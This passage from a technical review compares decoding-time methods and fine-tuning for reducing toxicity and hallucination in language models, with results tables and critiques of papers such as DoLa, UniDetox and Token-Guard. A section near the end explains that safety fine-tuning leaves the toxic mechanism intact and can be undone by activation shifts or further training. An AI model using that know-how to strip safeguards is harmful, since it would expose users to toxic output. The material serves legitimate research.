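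Xu and colleagues propose better labelling and training methods that can cope with biased data, though they describe the debiasing methods of 2021 as far from perfect. SASA's training data may make the problem worse, because it counts a comment as toxic if even one annotator objected to it. Ko and colleagues ran a related check on Llama 2 7B, using openings of texts about American actors. Without control, the toxicity probability was 6.6% for women and 3.1% for men. With RAD it was 0.3% for women and zero for men, and with SASA it was zero for both. Both methods reduced toxic text about women, but a model could pass this check by writing bland or irrelevant sentences, so the check does not measure the losses that Xu and colleagues found.

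## Can a change of decoding reduce hallucination?

Changing the decoding method can prevent some hallucinations, but the largest gains are on older base models, and none of the methods can supply a fact that is missing from both the model and the prompt. The scores that suppress toxicity are little use against hallucination, because a classifier can usually recognise an insult from its wording but can't tell a wrong birthday from a right one that way. Decoding methods therefore rely on other signals. Some reduce randomness where a random choice does the most harm. Others compare a model's early and late layers, its answers with and without a document, or several answers to the same question.

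### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, designed factual-nucleus sampling around the idea that a random choice does more harm late in a sentence than early. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still lead to a true statement, but only a few continuations are true, and their model's choice, "a Lutheran minister", was not one of them. The method therefore shrinks the nucleus, the share of probability that the decoder keeps, with each token:

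p_t = max(ω, p · λ^(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the share decays, and ω is the lowest value it can take. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.59 at the fifth and 0.3 at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts.

In the main test, Lee and colleagues had a base model with 1.3 billion parameters continue true statements. They counted how many of the names and similar details in its text were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. They also used a classifier to find continuations that followed from sentences in Wikipedia.

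| Decoding | Details not in the article | Continuations supported | Diversity | Repetitive endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

With ω = 0.3, factual-nucleus sampling was almost as accurate as greedy decoding and much less repetitive. At the same level of diversity, it also made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling with a lower p. It scored eleven times higher than greedy decoding on diversity, but that comparison is less informative because the measure pools ten continuations per prompt, and greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times.

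These error rates are probably too high, since a detail can be true without appearing in one particular article. They agreed fairly well with one researcher's fact-checking (a correlation of −0.77 with factual accuracy), but the correlation weakened to −0.46 when two crowdworkers also voted.

The experiments also give a rough estimate of how much base-model hallucination comes from random sampling. Switching from nucleus sampling to greedy decoding cut the error rate from 52.4% to 39.9% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 33.3% to 20.9% in one with 530 billion parameters. That is about a quarter of the smaller model's errors and over a third of the larger one's. The remaining errors occurred even without random sampling. For example, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. Shrinking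 the nucleus cannot correct a mistake like this. It should also do little for an assistant whose most likely token already has nearly all the probability.

### Contrasting a model's layers

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers and normally computes logits only from the last one. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compute a second set from an earlier layer and compare the two. Their example concerns the capital of Washington state. Seattle, the state's best-known city, has a similar probability at every layer, whereas the right answer, Olympia, becomes more probable in the later layers. DoLa favours tokens that gain probability in this way:

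score(z) = ln q_last(z) − ln q_early(z)

A softmax over these scores makes each token's new probability proportional to q_last / q_early. Suppose the last layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%, while the earlier layer gives them 50% and 10%. The ratios are 1 and 4, so Seattle's probability falls to 20% and Olympia's rises to 80%.

As with DExperts, a large ratio could make an absurd token likely, so DoLa chooses only among tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the last layer's most probable token. At every step, it uses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It picks this layer from a range that the researchers select with test examples.

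The method assumes that late changes reflect factual knowledge. In an example from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model from 2023, predictions for a name and a date kept changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" settled about halfway through the layers. But a word's growing probability across layers can also reflect "an increasingly confident mistake", as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. If a model has learned a popular myth, the myth may gain probability in the later layers just as a fact would.

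Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of informative answers that were true, calculated from the published figures.

| LLaMA model | True and informative, ordinary | True and informative, DoLa | True if informative, ordinary | True if informative, DoLa |
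|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9% | 40.8% | 28% | 42% |
| 13B | 32.4% | 44.6% | 35% | 47% |
| 33B | 31.7% | 49.1% | 46% | 53% |
| 65B | 34.8% | 49.2% | 41% | 52% |

Part of the gain came from answering more often. The 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of questions under ordinary decoding but only 8.2% with DoLa. Such replies count as true but uninformative, so the share of all its answers that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide. Still, the informative answers became more accurate at every model size (last two columns).

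The gains were smaller on FACTOR, a test in which the model has to give the true ending of a passage a higher probability than three false ones. On the Wikipedia part, accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points for the 7B and 13B models, by 0.8 for 33B and by 0.2 for 65B. The best range of earlier layers also differed between the two tests, so someone using DoLa on a new task may need labelled examples to choose the range.

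### Do the gains survive in newer models?

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested DoLa on the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, seven versions of DoLa scored between 58% and 60%, compared with 61% for greedy decoding. The official code did not work with Llama 3, so Sun wrote a new implementation.

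The shortfall is only two to six questions, too few to show that DoLa did harm. Sun's margins of error for other methods were about ±3 points on all 817 questions, which would be about ±6 points on 200 questions. At least for this model and implementation, the experiment therefore rules out anything like the original gain of 12 to 17 points, but not a gain of two or three points.

Other decoding methods did no better. TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts the logits, scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, a gap that could be due to chance. On HaluEval, which tests question answering from supplied knowledge, it scored 5.8 points below greedy decoding, which is unlikely to be chance. It changed 15% of the tokens, and more than half of these were function words such as "the", so most of its changes had little to do with facts.

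Contrasting two separate models mainly made answers more cautious. As Sun strengthened the contrast, the percentage of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the percentage of true ones stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend. Chuang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023, when contrasting the 33B LLaMA with the 7B one raised the larger model's rate of "I have no comment" replies from 38.1% to 62.7%.

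Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions, more than any decoding method did. But this comparison depends on which model marks the answers. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the original judge, a Llama model, the score for the greedy answers to all 817 questions fell from 61.1% to 39.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answers raised the score by 3.1 points under the Llama judge but lowered it by 3.9 under Astra. Astra could not re-mark the step-by-step answers because Sun no longer had them.

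Two other papers from 2026 report gains, though on tests in which the model only ranks answers supplied by the researchers. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 25.3% to 34.6% for LLaMA-7B and from 31.5% to 36.8% for Google's Gemma-7B. But methods of this kind made the smaller Gemma-2-2B less accurate on FACTOR. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* reports that its method beat ordinary decoding on both tests with Llama 3 8B.

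Better ranking of supplied answers does not guarantee more accurate writing, because a model might rank the true answer first and still generate a false one. Post-training may also have already achieved much of what a layer contrast can do, as Sun suggests, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly. There appears to be no published test of DoLa on the leading commercial models, and outside researchers can't run one because they have no access to the layers.

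### Contrasting answers with and without a document

A supplied document gives the decoder a clearer source of evidence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, found that models sometimes ignore it in favour of what they remember. When a document said that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that the country had won it twice. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and combines the logits:

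new logits = (1 + α) · logits with document − α · logits without document

This multiplies each token's with-document probability by (p_with / p_without)^α, which boosts tokens that the document makes more likely. Suppose the document's answer has a logit of 1.0 with the document and 0 without it, while the answer the model remembers has a logit of 1.5 with the document and 3 without it.

| α | Logit, document's answer | Logit, remembered answer | Chance of document's answer | Chance of remembered answer |
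|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 88% | 12% |

At α = 1, the error rate falls from 62% to 12% if the document is right, but rises from 38% to 88% if the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. The formula measures only how much the document changes the prediction, not whether the document is true. Huang notes that the token that depends most on a passage may be the wrong date in it.

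Shi and colleagues tested the method on summarizing news articles, with α = 0.5, and on answering questions with the help of a document, with α = 1. In some of the question tests, they used documents in which a random name had replaced the right answer, and counted that name as correct. The table compares LLaMA 30B, a base model, with FLAN-T5 11B, which Google had trained to follow instructions. Each cell gives the score without and with the method. The summary scores measure consistency with the article, and the others are percentages of answers that matched the document.

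| Test | LLaMA 30B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| One-sentence summaries, BBC | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| Questions, original document | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| Questions, altered document | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

LLaMA improved much more than FLAN-T5, which already used the document well. FLAN-T5 even lost accuracy with the original documents, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on the same questions. On altered documents, a higher score means the model gave more answers that are false in the real world. That is the right behaviour when a user asks what a document says, but not when the user wants the truth.

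### When the document is wrong or unnecessary

The contrast can do harm even when the document is right. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with or without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

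A likely explanation is that the formula favours answers whose logits rise with the passage, even over a correct answer that already had a high logit without it. Suppose Gambon has a logit of 5 both with and without the passage, while the mention of the first actor raises Harris's from 0.5 to 3. With α = 1, Gambon's new logit is 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 and Harris's is 2 × 3 − 0.5 = 5.5. Gambon's probability falls from 88% to 38%, even though the passage supports that answer.

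Tao and Agrawal's own method, NWCAD, first checks whether the contrast is needed. At each step it chooses between three options:

- If the predictions with and without the document are similar, and the one without has a clear favourite, it ignores the document.
- Otherwise, if the prediction with the document has a clear favourite, it uses that prediction unchanged.
- If neither condition holds, it applies a contrast.

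NWCAD was tested on assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and on Ministral 3 8B, a model from late 2025. It gave the best overall balance between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, and it rarely needed the contrast. However, the main test set favours that result, because its "helpful" documents were ones from which ordinary decoding already got the right answer. On these questions, a contrast could match ordinary decoding but never beat it.

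Newer assistants also abandon correct answers even without contrastive decoding. When Tao and Agrawal added a misleading passage, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 became less accurate on questions they had previously answered correctly. GPT-5.5 similarly tends to abandon correct medical answers after reading an outdated document. A decoder that increased the influence of documents would make this over-reliance worse.

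### Checking the text during generation

Token-Guard, from Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, checks text as the model writes it and replaces the parts that score poorly. It begins with a prompt that tells the model to rely on the supplied text and use a fixed answer format. The checks then work at three levels:

- **Tokens.** Each candidate gets a score of 0.6 times its similarity to the text so far plus 0.4 times its probability. The method rejects candidates that score below 0.4.
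- **Segments.** The method groups accepted tokens into segments and scores these for the quality of their tokens, smoothness and similarity to the input. It keeps segments scoring at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In between, it rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours up to three times.
- **Whole answers.** It combines segments into candidate answers, scores their consistency and compares them with relevant knowledge sources. If the best result is too weak after two rounds, it replies "cannot answer".

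Similarity here compares the lists of numbers that represent the text in the model, not the words themselves. With these weights, a token with a probability of 5% passes if its similarity is 0.7, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. A token with a probability of 90% fails if its similarity is 0.05. The early checks therefore favour tokens that fit the topic, but a false name can fit as well as a true one. Gayle Forman, for example, is a plausible author for a novel adapted into a romantic film.

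Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions, most with a supplied passage. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, with averages given out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Best other decoding method | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 |

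The improvement is large, but F1 also depends on whether an answer is short and in the expected form, so it is not a hallucination rate. On two sets of questions, removing Token-Guard's prompt lowered Llama's average from 56.2 to 43.9. This was still well above the 29.5 for ordinary decoding, so the prompt explains only part of the gain. Removing the token check had a larger effect, reducing the average to 37.3.

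Token-Guard also failed in some cases. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and long passages, it scored 15.7, compared with 32.7 for step-by-step reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot compensate for missing domain knowledge". It took 113 seconds per question on average, compared with about 10 for step-by-step reasoning, and generated 16 times as many tokens. No independent test of it seems to have appeared.

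### Declining to answer when samples disagree

Instead of steering the model towards a better answer, a system can try to detect guesses and withhold them. One approach works within decoding. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, which Huang describes, combines logits from three prompts:

new logits = w₁ · memory + w₂ · document + (1 − w₁ − w₂) · abstention

The memory prompt contains only the question, the document prompt adds the passage, and the abstention prompt tells the model to abstain. The memory and document prompts get weights w₁ and w₂, which depend on how confident the model is with each source. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the abstention prompt gets the remaining 0.7. But a model can be confident in a false memory or a misleading document, and then this method will answer instead of abstaining.

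Another approach is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact should keep giving it, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time. The wording of correct answers also varies, so researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. The system answers only if the entropy is below a chosen limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues that found the approach effective at detecting arbitrary wrong answers.

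Semantic entropy works much less well on some newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven sets of questions with four models, including GPT-5.4, usually with ten answers per question. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62.

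When models hallucinated, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the questions. Semantic entropy is zero in such cases. Post-training probably makes them more common. If an assistant assigns a probability of 98% to a wrong answer, all ten samples will give that answer 82% of the time.

Pawar and colleagues therefore added other signals, such as token probabilities and finer measures of how similar the answers were. The best method for each set of questions reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. The best method varied between sets, and picking it after the test makes detection look better than it would be in practice. The sets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each. Even token probabilities missed many errors that a model repeated with confidence. A stricter limit would catch more hallucinations but also withhold more correct answers.

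### Why no decoder can supply a missing fact

Each method can reach a different kind of hallucination.

| Method | Can help when | Cannot help when |
|---|---|---|
| Factual-nucleus sampling | The right answer is the favourite, but a random draw misses it | The favourite is wrong |
| DoLa | The right answer gains probability in later layers but has not overtaken a wrong one | A false belief gains probability in the same way |
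| Context-aware decoding | The document is right and the model neglects it | The document is wrong or lacks the answer |
| Token-Guard | The text drifts away from its source or topic | A false statement fits the topic |
| Semantic entropy | The model's guesses vary | The model repeats the same wrong answer |

Layers, hidden states and repeated samples all come from the same model and prompt. If someone's birthday appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, and the model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, they contain no information about the true date, so combining them cannot improve on a random guess.

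Semantic entropy works very well in this case if the model is calibrated, because ten random dates will all differ 88% of the time. The system can then decline to answer, but it still cannot give the right date. After post-training, a model may keep giving the same date, which removes this warning.

A checker with access to birth records could reject wrong dates until the model happened to produce the right one, which would take 365 attempts on average. The fact would then come from the records, and putting the relevant record in the prompt would be much easier.

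## Does controlled decoding work better than fine-tuning?

Neither approach is consistently better. In direct comparisons on toxicity, decoding methods do better than some kinds of fine-tuning and worse than others, and the result often depends on how much loss of variety or general knowledge is acceptable. Combining the two can be more efficient than controlled decoding alone. For hallucination, training probably accounts for most of the recent improvement. The direct comparisons all used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

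### Training GPT-2 on clean text

Gehman and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2020, mostly on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They tried two kinds of fine-tuning:

- **Clean text.** They trained the model further on about 150,000 web documents from the least toxic 2% of a large collection. As a check, they trained another copy on about as many highly toxic documents.
- **Labelled text.** They put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker in front of each document in a random sample, trained the model on the result, and then placed the "non-toxic" marker before every prompt.

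They also tried three decoding methods. PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to alter the model's stored record of the text. Vocabulary shifting adds a fixed bonus to the logits of tokens associated with clean text, whatever the context. A word filter bans listed swearwords and slurs. The table shows toxicity probabilities.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
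| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning on clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled text | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

PPLM appears to win, but it had an easier test. It was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods, and they did not correct for the difference. Fewer tries mean fewer chances to write something toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be

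1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) = 0.37

This is the highest value consistent with the result. If the risk came entirely from a few prompts that nearly always led to toxic text, extra tries would barely raise the figure above 0.17. Fine-tuning on clean text scored 0.23, which lies between these limits, so the experiment does not show which method was better. The same is true for toxic prompts, where PPLM's figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.81.

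PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and sampled from only the 10 most probable tokens. The larger model probably made little difference, since in a separate comparison both sizes had a toxicity probability of 0.47 on harmless prompts without control.

A later test by Welbl and colleagues, which used 25 continuations for every method, suggests that training on clean text does beat PPLM. But simply filtering the model's drafts beat both, so the result is stronger evidence about PPLM than about decoding in general.

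Fine-tuning on clean text made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from 18.0 to 18.6. That average can hide larger losses, such as those later found for text by and about minority groups.

### The same reward and the same drift

A fairer comparison gives both approaches the same reward and measures how far each moves from the original model to earn it. Mudgal and colleagues did this with the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They compared their prefix scorers and best-of-K with three ways of changing the weights:

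- **PPO** is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable in small steps.
- **DPO** trains on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against the original model.
- **IPO** resembles DPO but has an extra restraint against learning the preferences too rigidly.

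The first reward was the length of the answer, which a program can measure exactly. Blockwise control with K = 6 produced answers about as long as those from best-of-50, with about the same drift. Both did better than all three fine-tuning methods, and tokenwise control also did better than DPO and IPO.

In blockwise control, a scorer trained by bootstrapping (CD-Q) did as well as best-of-K, while one trained on final labels, as in FUDGE, did much worse. The FUDGE scorer probably did worse because its length predictions were far noisier.

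The second reward came from a model trained on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Tokenwise control gained little. Blockwise control clearly beat PPO and IPO, but best-of-K did best, probably because its reward model was more accurate than the prefix scorers. In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-K again came first, followed by blockwise control and then IPO.

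The drift figures for best-of-K and blockwise control are upper limits, so the comparison may understate how well they did. But at the same drift, these methods take more computation, because they write K drafts while a fine-tuned model writes one answer. Mudgal and colleagues therefore also let the DPO model write K answers and keep the best. With 4, 8 or 16 drafts each, blockwise control still produced longer answers than DPO at the same drift.

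### Using both together

Mudgal and colleagues also applied their scorer to a model already trained with DPO. At a total drift of about 5 nats, the combination needed K = 8 to match blockwise control alone with K = 32 on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The formula for drift explains why fewer drafts were needed. For an answer written in two blocks, the upper limit on drift is 2.4 nats at K = 8 and 5.0 nats at K = 32. The limit grows roughly with the logarithm of K, so the last few nats require many more drafts than the first. DPO had already supplied about 2.5 nats, so control had to supply only half of the drift. With K = 4, adding blockwise control to the DPO model worked about as well as adding best-of-K.

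Controlled decoding was also easier to adapt. The scorer trained for the smallest PaLM 2 worked on two larger versions without retraining. Steering towards helpful and harmless answers made them longer, so the researchers added a second score that favoured shorter ones. This kept answers about the same length but gave up some of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness. A fine-tuned model would need new training for each balance between the two scores.

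None of these experiments measured toxicity separately. Mudgal and colleagues also warn that the methods they tried did not consistently improve safety, so a method that makes answers longer may not prevent insults.

### Toxicity in models with 7 billion parameters

*Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) compared controlled decoding with fine-tuning on toxicity. Its decoding method, NADO, works much like FUDGE, using a smaller model to score prefixes.

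Their own method fine-tunes the main model to imitate the probabilities NADO would produce. It then trains a new scorer on the fine-tuned model and repeats the process. A penalty keeps the model's predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text close to the original model's.

The experiments used LLaMA 7B and Falcon 7B, two base models from 2023, with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic. It also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on tests of commonsense reasoning. It omits Falcon's MMLU scores, which were close to chance.

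| Method | LLaMA, toxic | LLaMA, MMLU | LLaMA, common sense | Falcon, toxic | Falcon, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered text | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 74.4 |
| NADO decoding | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning to imitate NADO | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 74.5 |

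On LLaMA, reinforcement learning beat controlled decoding on all three measures. On Falcon, controlled decoding removed more toxicity than reinforcement learning, but it also reduced common sense more. Fine-tuning to imitate NADO was at least as good as NADO on every measure. Merely removing toxic examples from the fine-tuning text had very little effect.

The models kept their abilities largely because of the extra penalty. Without it, the fine-tuned LLaMA scored 30.4% on MMLU, slightly lower than with NADO decoding. NADO's scorer was trained on continuations of statements about minority groups, but it also changed the answers to exam questions. An operator could avoid this loss by turning the scorer off for such tasks, because NADO leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is harder to turn off unless the operator also keeps a copy of the original model.

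### Fine-tuning on text made by a decoder

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) also used a decoding method to generate training data in *UniDetox*. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic model. They then sampled text that had a much higher probability under the original GPT-2 XL than under the toxic model, leaving out tokens that had a low probability under the original. Finally, they fine-tuned other models on this text.

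Lu and colleagues explain why this should work by treating the hate-speech training as a small step τ in the space of the model's weights. For any text x,

ln p_original(x) − ln p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ ln p_original(x)

The left side is the score that guides the sampling. On the right, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which training on x would move the weights. Training on high-scoring text therefore tends to move the weights in the opposite direction from training on the hate speech. The approximation applies to the model that wrote the text, so whether the text also works on other models has to be tested.

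The comparison included a version of DExperts that uses a toxic expert but no clean one. The table shows toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations of ToxiGen prompts about people with disabilities, a group the researchers had left out of the hate-speech training. It lists UniDetox at both a high and a low learning rate (the size of each training step).

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity | MMLU |
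|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | None | 0.82 | 17.3 | 0.41 | 34.4% |
| | DExperts | 0.65 | 28.2 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
| | UniDetox, high | 0.17 | 10.6 | 0.27 | 30.2% |
| | UniDetox, low | 0.56 | 16.6 | 0.38 | 34.1% |
| Falcon 7B | None | 0.53 | 10.7 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| | DExperts | 0.25 | 28.7 | 0.38 | 37.9% |
| | UniDetox, high | 0.27 | 7.9 | 0.23 | 34.0% |
| | UniDetox, low | 0.39 | 31.6 | 0.33 | 33.6% |
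| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.49 | 8.6 | 0.42 | 41.7% |
| | DExperts | 0.35 | 9.9 | 0.39 | 39.7% |
| | UniDetox, high | 0.26 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 36.3% |
| | UniDetox, low | 0.45 | 9.0 | 0.39 | 37.3% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that UniDetox detoxifies all three models best, but DExperts did slightly better on Falcon. With the high learning rate, UniDetox also cut diversity by between a third and a half and lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points. Its low perplexity may therefore reflect repetitive text, which is easy to predict, rather than better writing.

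The low learning rate preserved more variety, but at that rate DExperts produced less toxic text than UniDetox on Falcon and Llama 2 and kept higher MMLU scores. UniDetox was better only on OPT. Someone who wants the least toxic text, even if variety and knowledge suffer, might choose UniDetox, but DExperts would often be better for someone who cares about all three.

The tuning rules may also explain why DExperts did so much better on Falcon. Lu and colleagues aimed to keep DExperts' perplexity within 10% of UniDetox's highest value for the same model. That limit was about 9.9 on Llama 2 but almost 35 on Falcon, so they could steer Falcon much harder.

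Fine-tuning on plain samples from GPT-2 XL, chosen without the toxic model, also reduced toxicity, from 0.82 to 0.59 on OPT and from 0.53 to 0.40 on Falcon, but only from 0.49 to 0.47 on Llama 2. Some of UniDetox's benefit may therefore come from further training on any mostly harmless text.

On GPT-2 Large, DPO suppressed toxicity almost as well as LTLA, the best decoding method. Yidou-Weng and colleagues, who developed LTLA, report a toxicity probability of 0.026 for DPO and 0.015 for LTLA. DPO's text was also less varied, with a diversity of 0.76 compared with 0.85. The toxicity difference is unreliable because their table seems to mix scores from different versions of the Perspective API. If DPO's score came from the older version, rescoring might well put DPO ahead.

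### What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

Training a model not to write toxic text does not necessarily remove its ability to do so. In one of Meng and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 7B learned to classify online comments by toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.910 to 0.966, but also raised the average toxicity of its own writing from 0.315 to 0.344. Fine-tuning with the toxicity penalty raised AUROC almost as much, to 0.959, and lowered the average toxicity of its writing to 0.288.

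*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that preference training works in a similar way. It summarizes a 2024 study of DPO by Andrew Lee and colleagues as finding that training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it. A simple shift in the model's internal numbers can bring the toxicity back. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that later fine-tuning can largely undo safety training, even when nobody intends it to.

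If the mechanism survives anyway, making it easier to find and suppress might help. Li and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

They then compared fine-tuning with activation steering, a method related to PPLM. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from clean text and pushes the numbers towards the clean side at each step, without changing the weights. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

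| Pretraining text | Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | Instruction training | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | Instruction training | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
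| | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in directions it shares with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. More exposure gives toxicity a more distinct direction. Once 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data, the benefit generally stopped growing or shrank.

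For the model with clean pretraining, weak steering beat both kinds of fine-tuning on both toxicity tests and harmed the model's predictions less. For the model whose pretraining included 4chan text, steering did better on ToxiGen and DPO did better on RealToxicityPrompts. But the comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the fine-tuning examples taught general helpfulness and did not target toxicity. Strong steering removed the most toxicity, but it raised the loss by 0.61, which corresponds to 84% higher perplexity.

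Neither approach gives permanent protection. Further training can undo the effects of fine-tuning, and changing the sampling settings can weaken them. Controlled decoding gives no protection if someone runs the same weights without it.

### Does detoxification carry over to other languages?

A model fine-tuned to be less toxic in one language may still produce toxic text in another. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned multilingual models on 300 neutral rewrites of toxic sentences, all in one language. They then had the models complete toxic sentences in several languages and scored the completions with the Perspective API.

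The table shows the average change across the test languages for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from 2024. Before fine-tuning, its average toxicity score was 23.1 out of 100.

| Training language | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Training in Spanish reduced toxicity in German from 30.3 to 13.5, a slightly larger drop than in Spanish itself. Training in Hindi raised toxicity in six of the seven test languages, including Hindi, where the score rose from 19.1 to 31.8. The result for English is uncertain because the paper's text reports a reduction of 2.3 points, but its table shows an increase of 2.0.

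Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to shared scripts and to how much of each language was in the pretraining data. They also say that training in Indo-European languages works better, but Hindi, which is Indo-European, had the worst result. English shares its script with Spanish and German and is usually the most common language in pretraining, yet it helped little if at all. The dataset had only 300 training sentences, so some of the variation may come from which sentences it contained.

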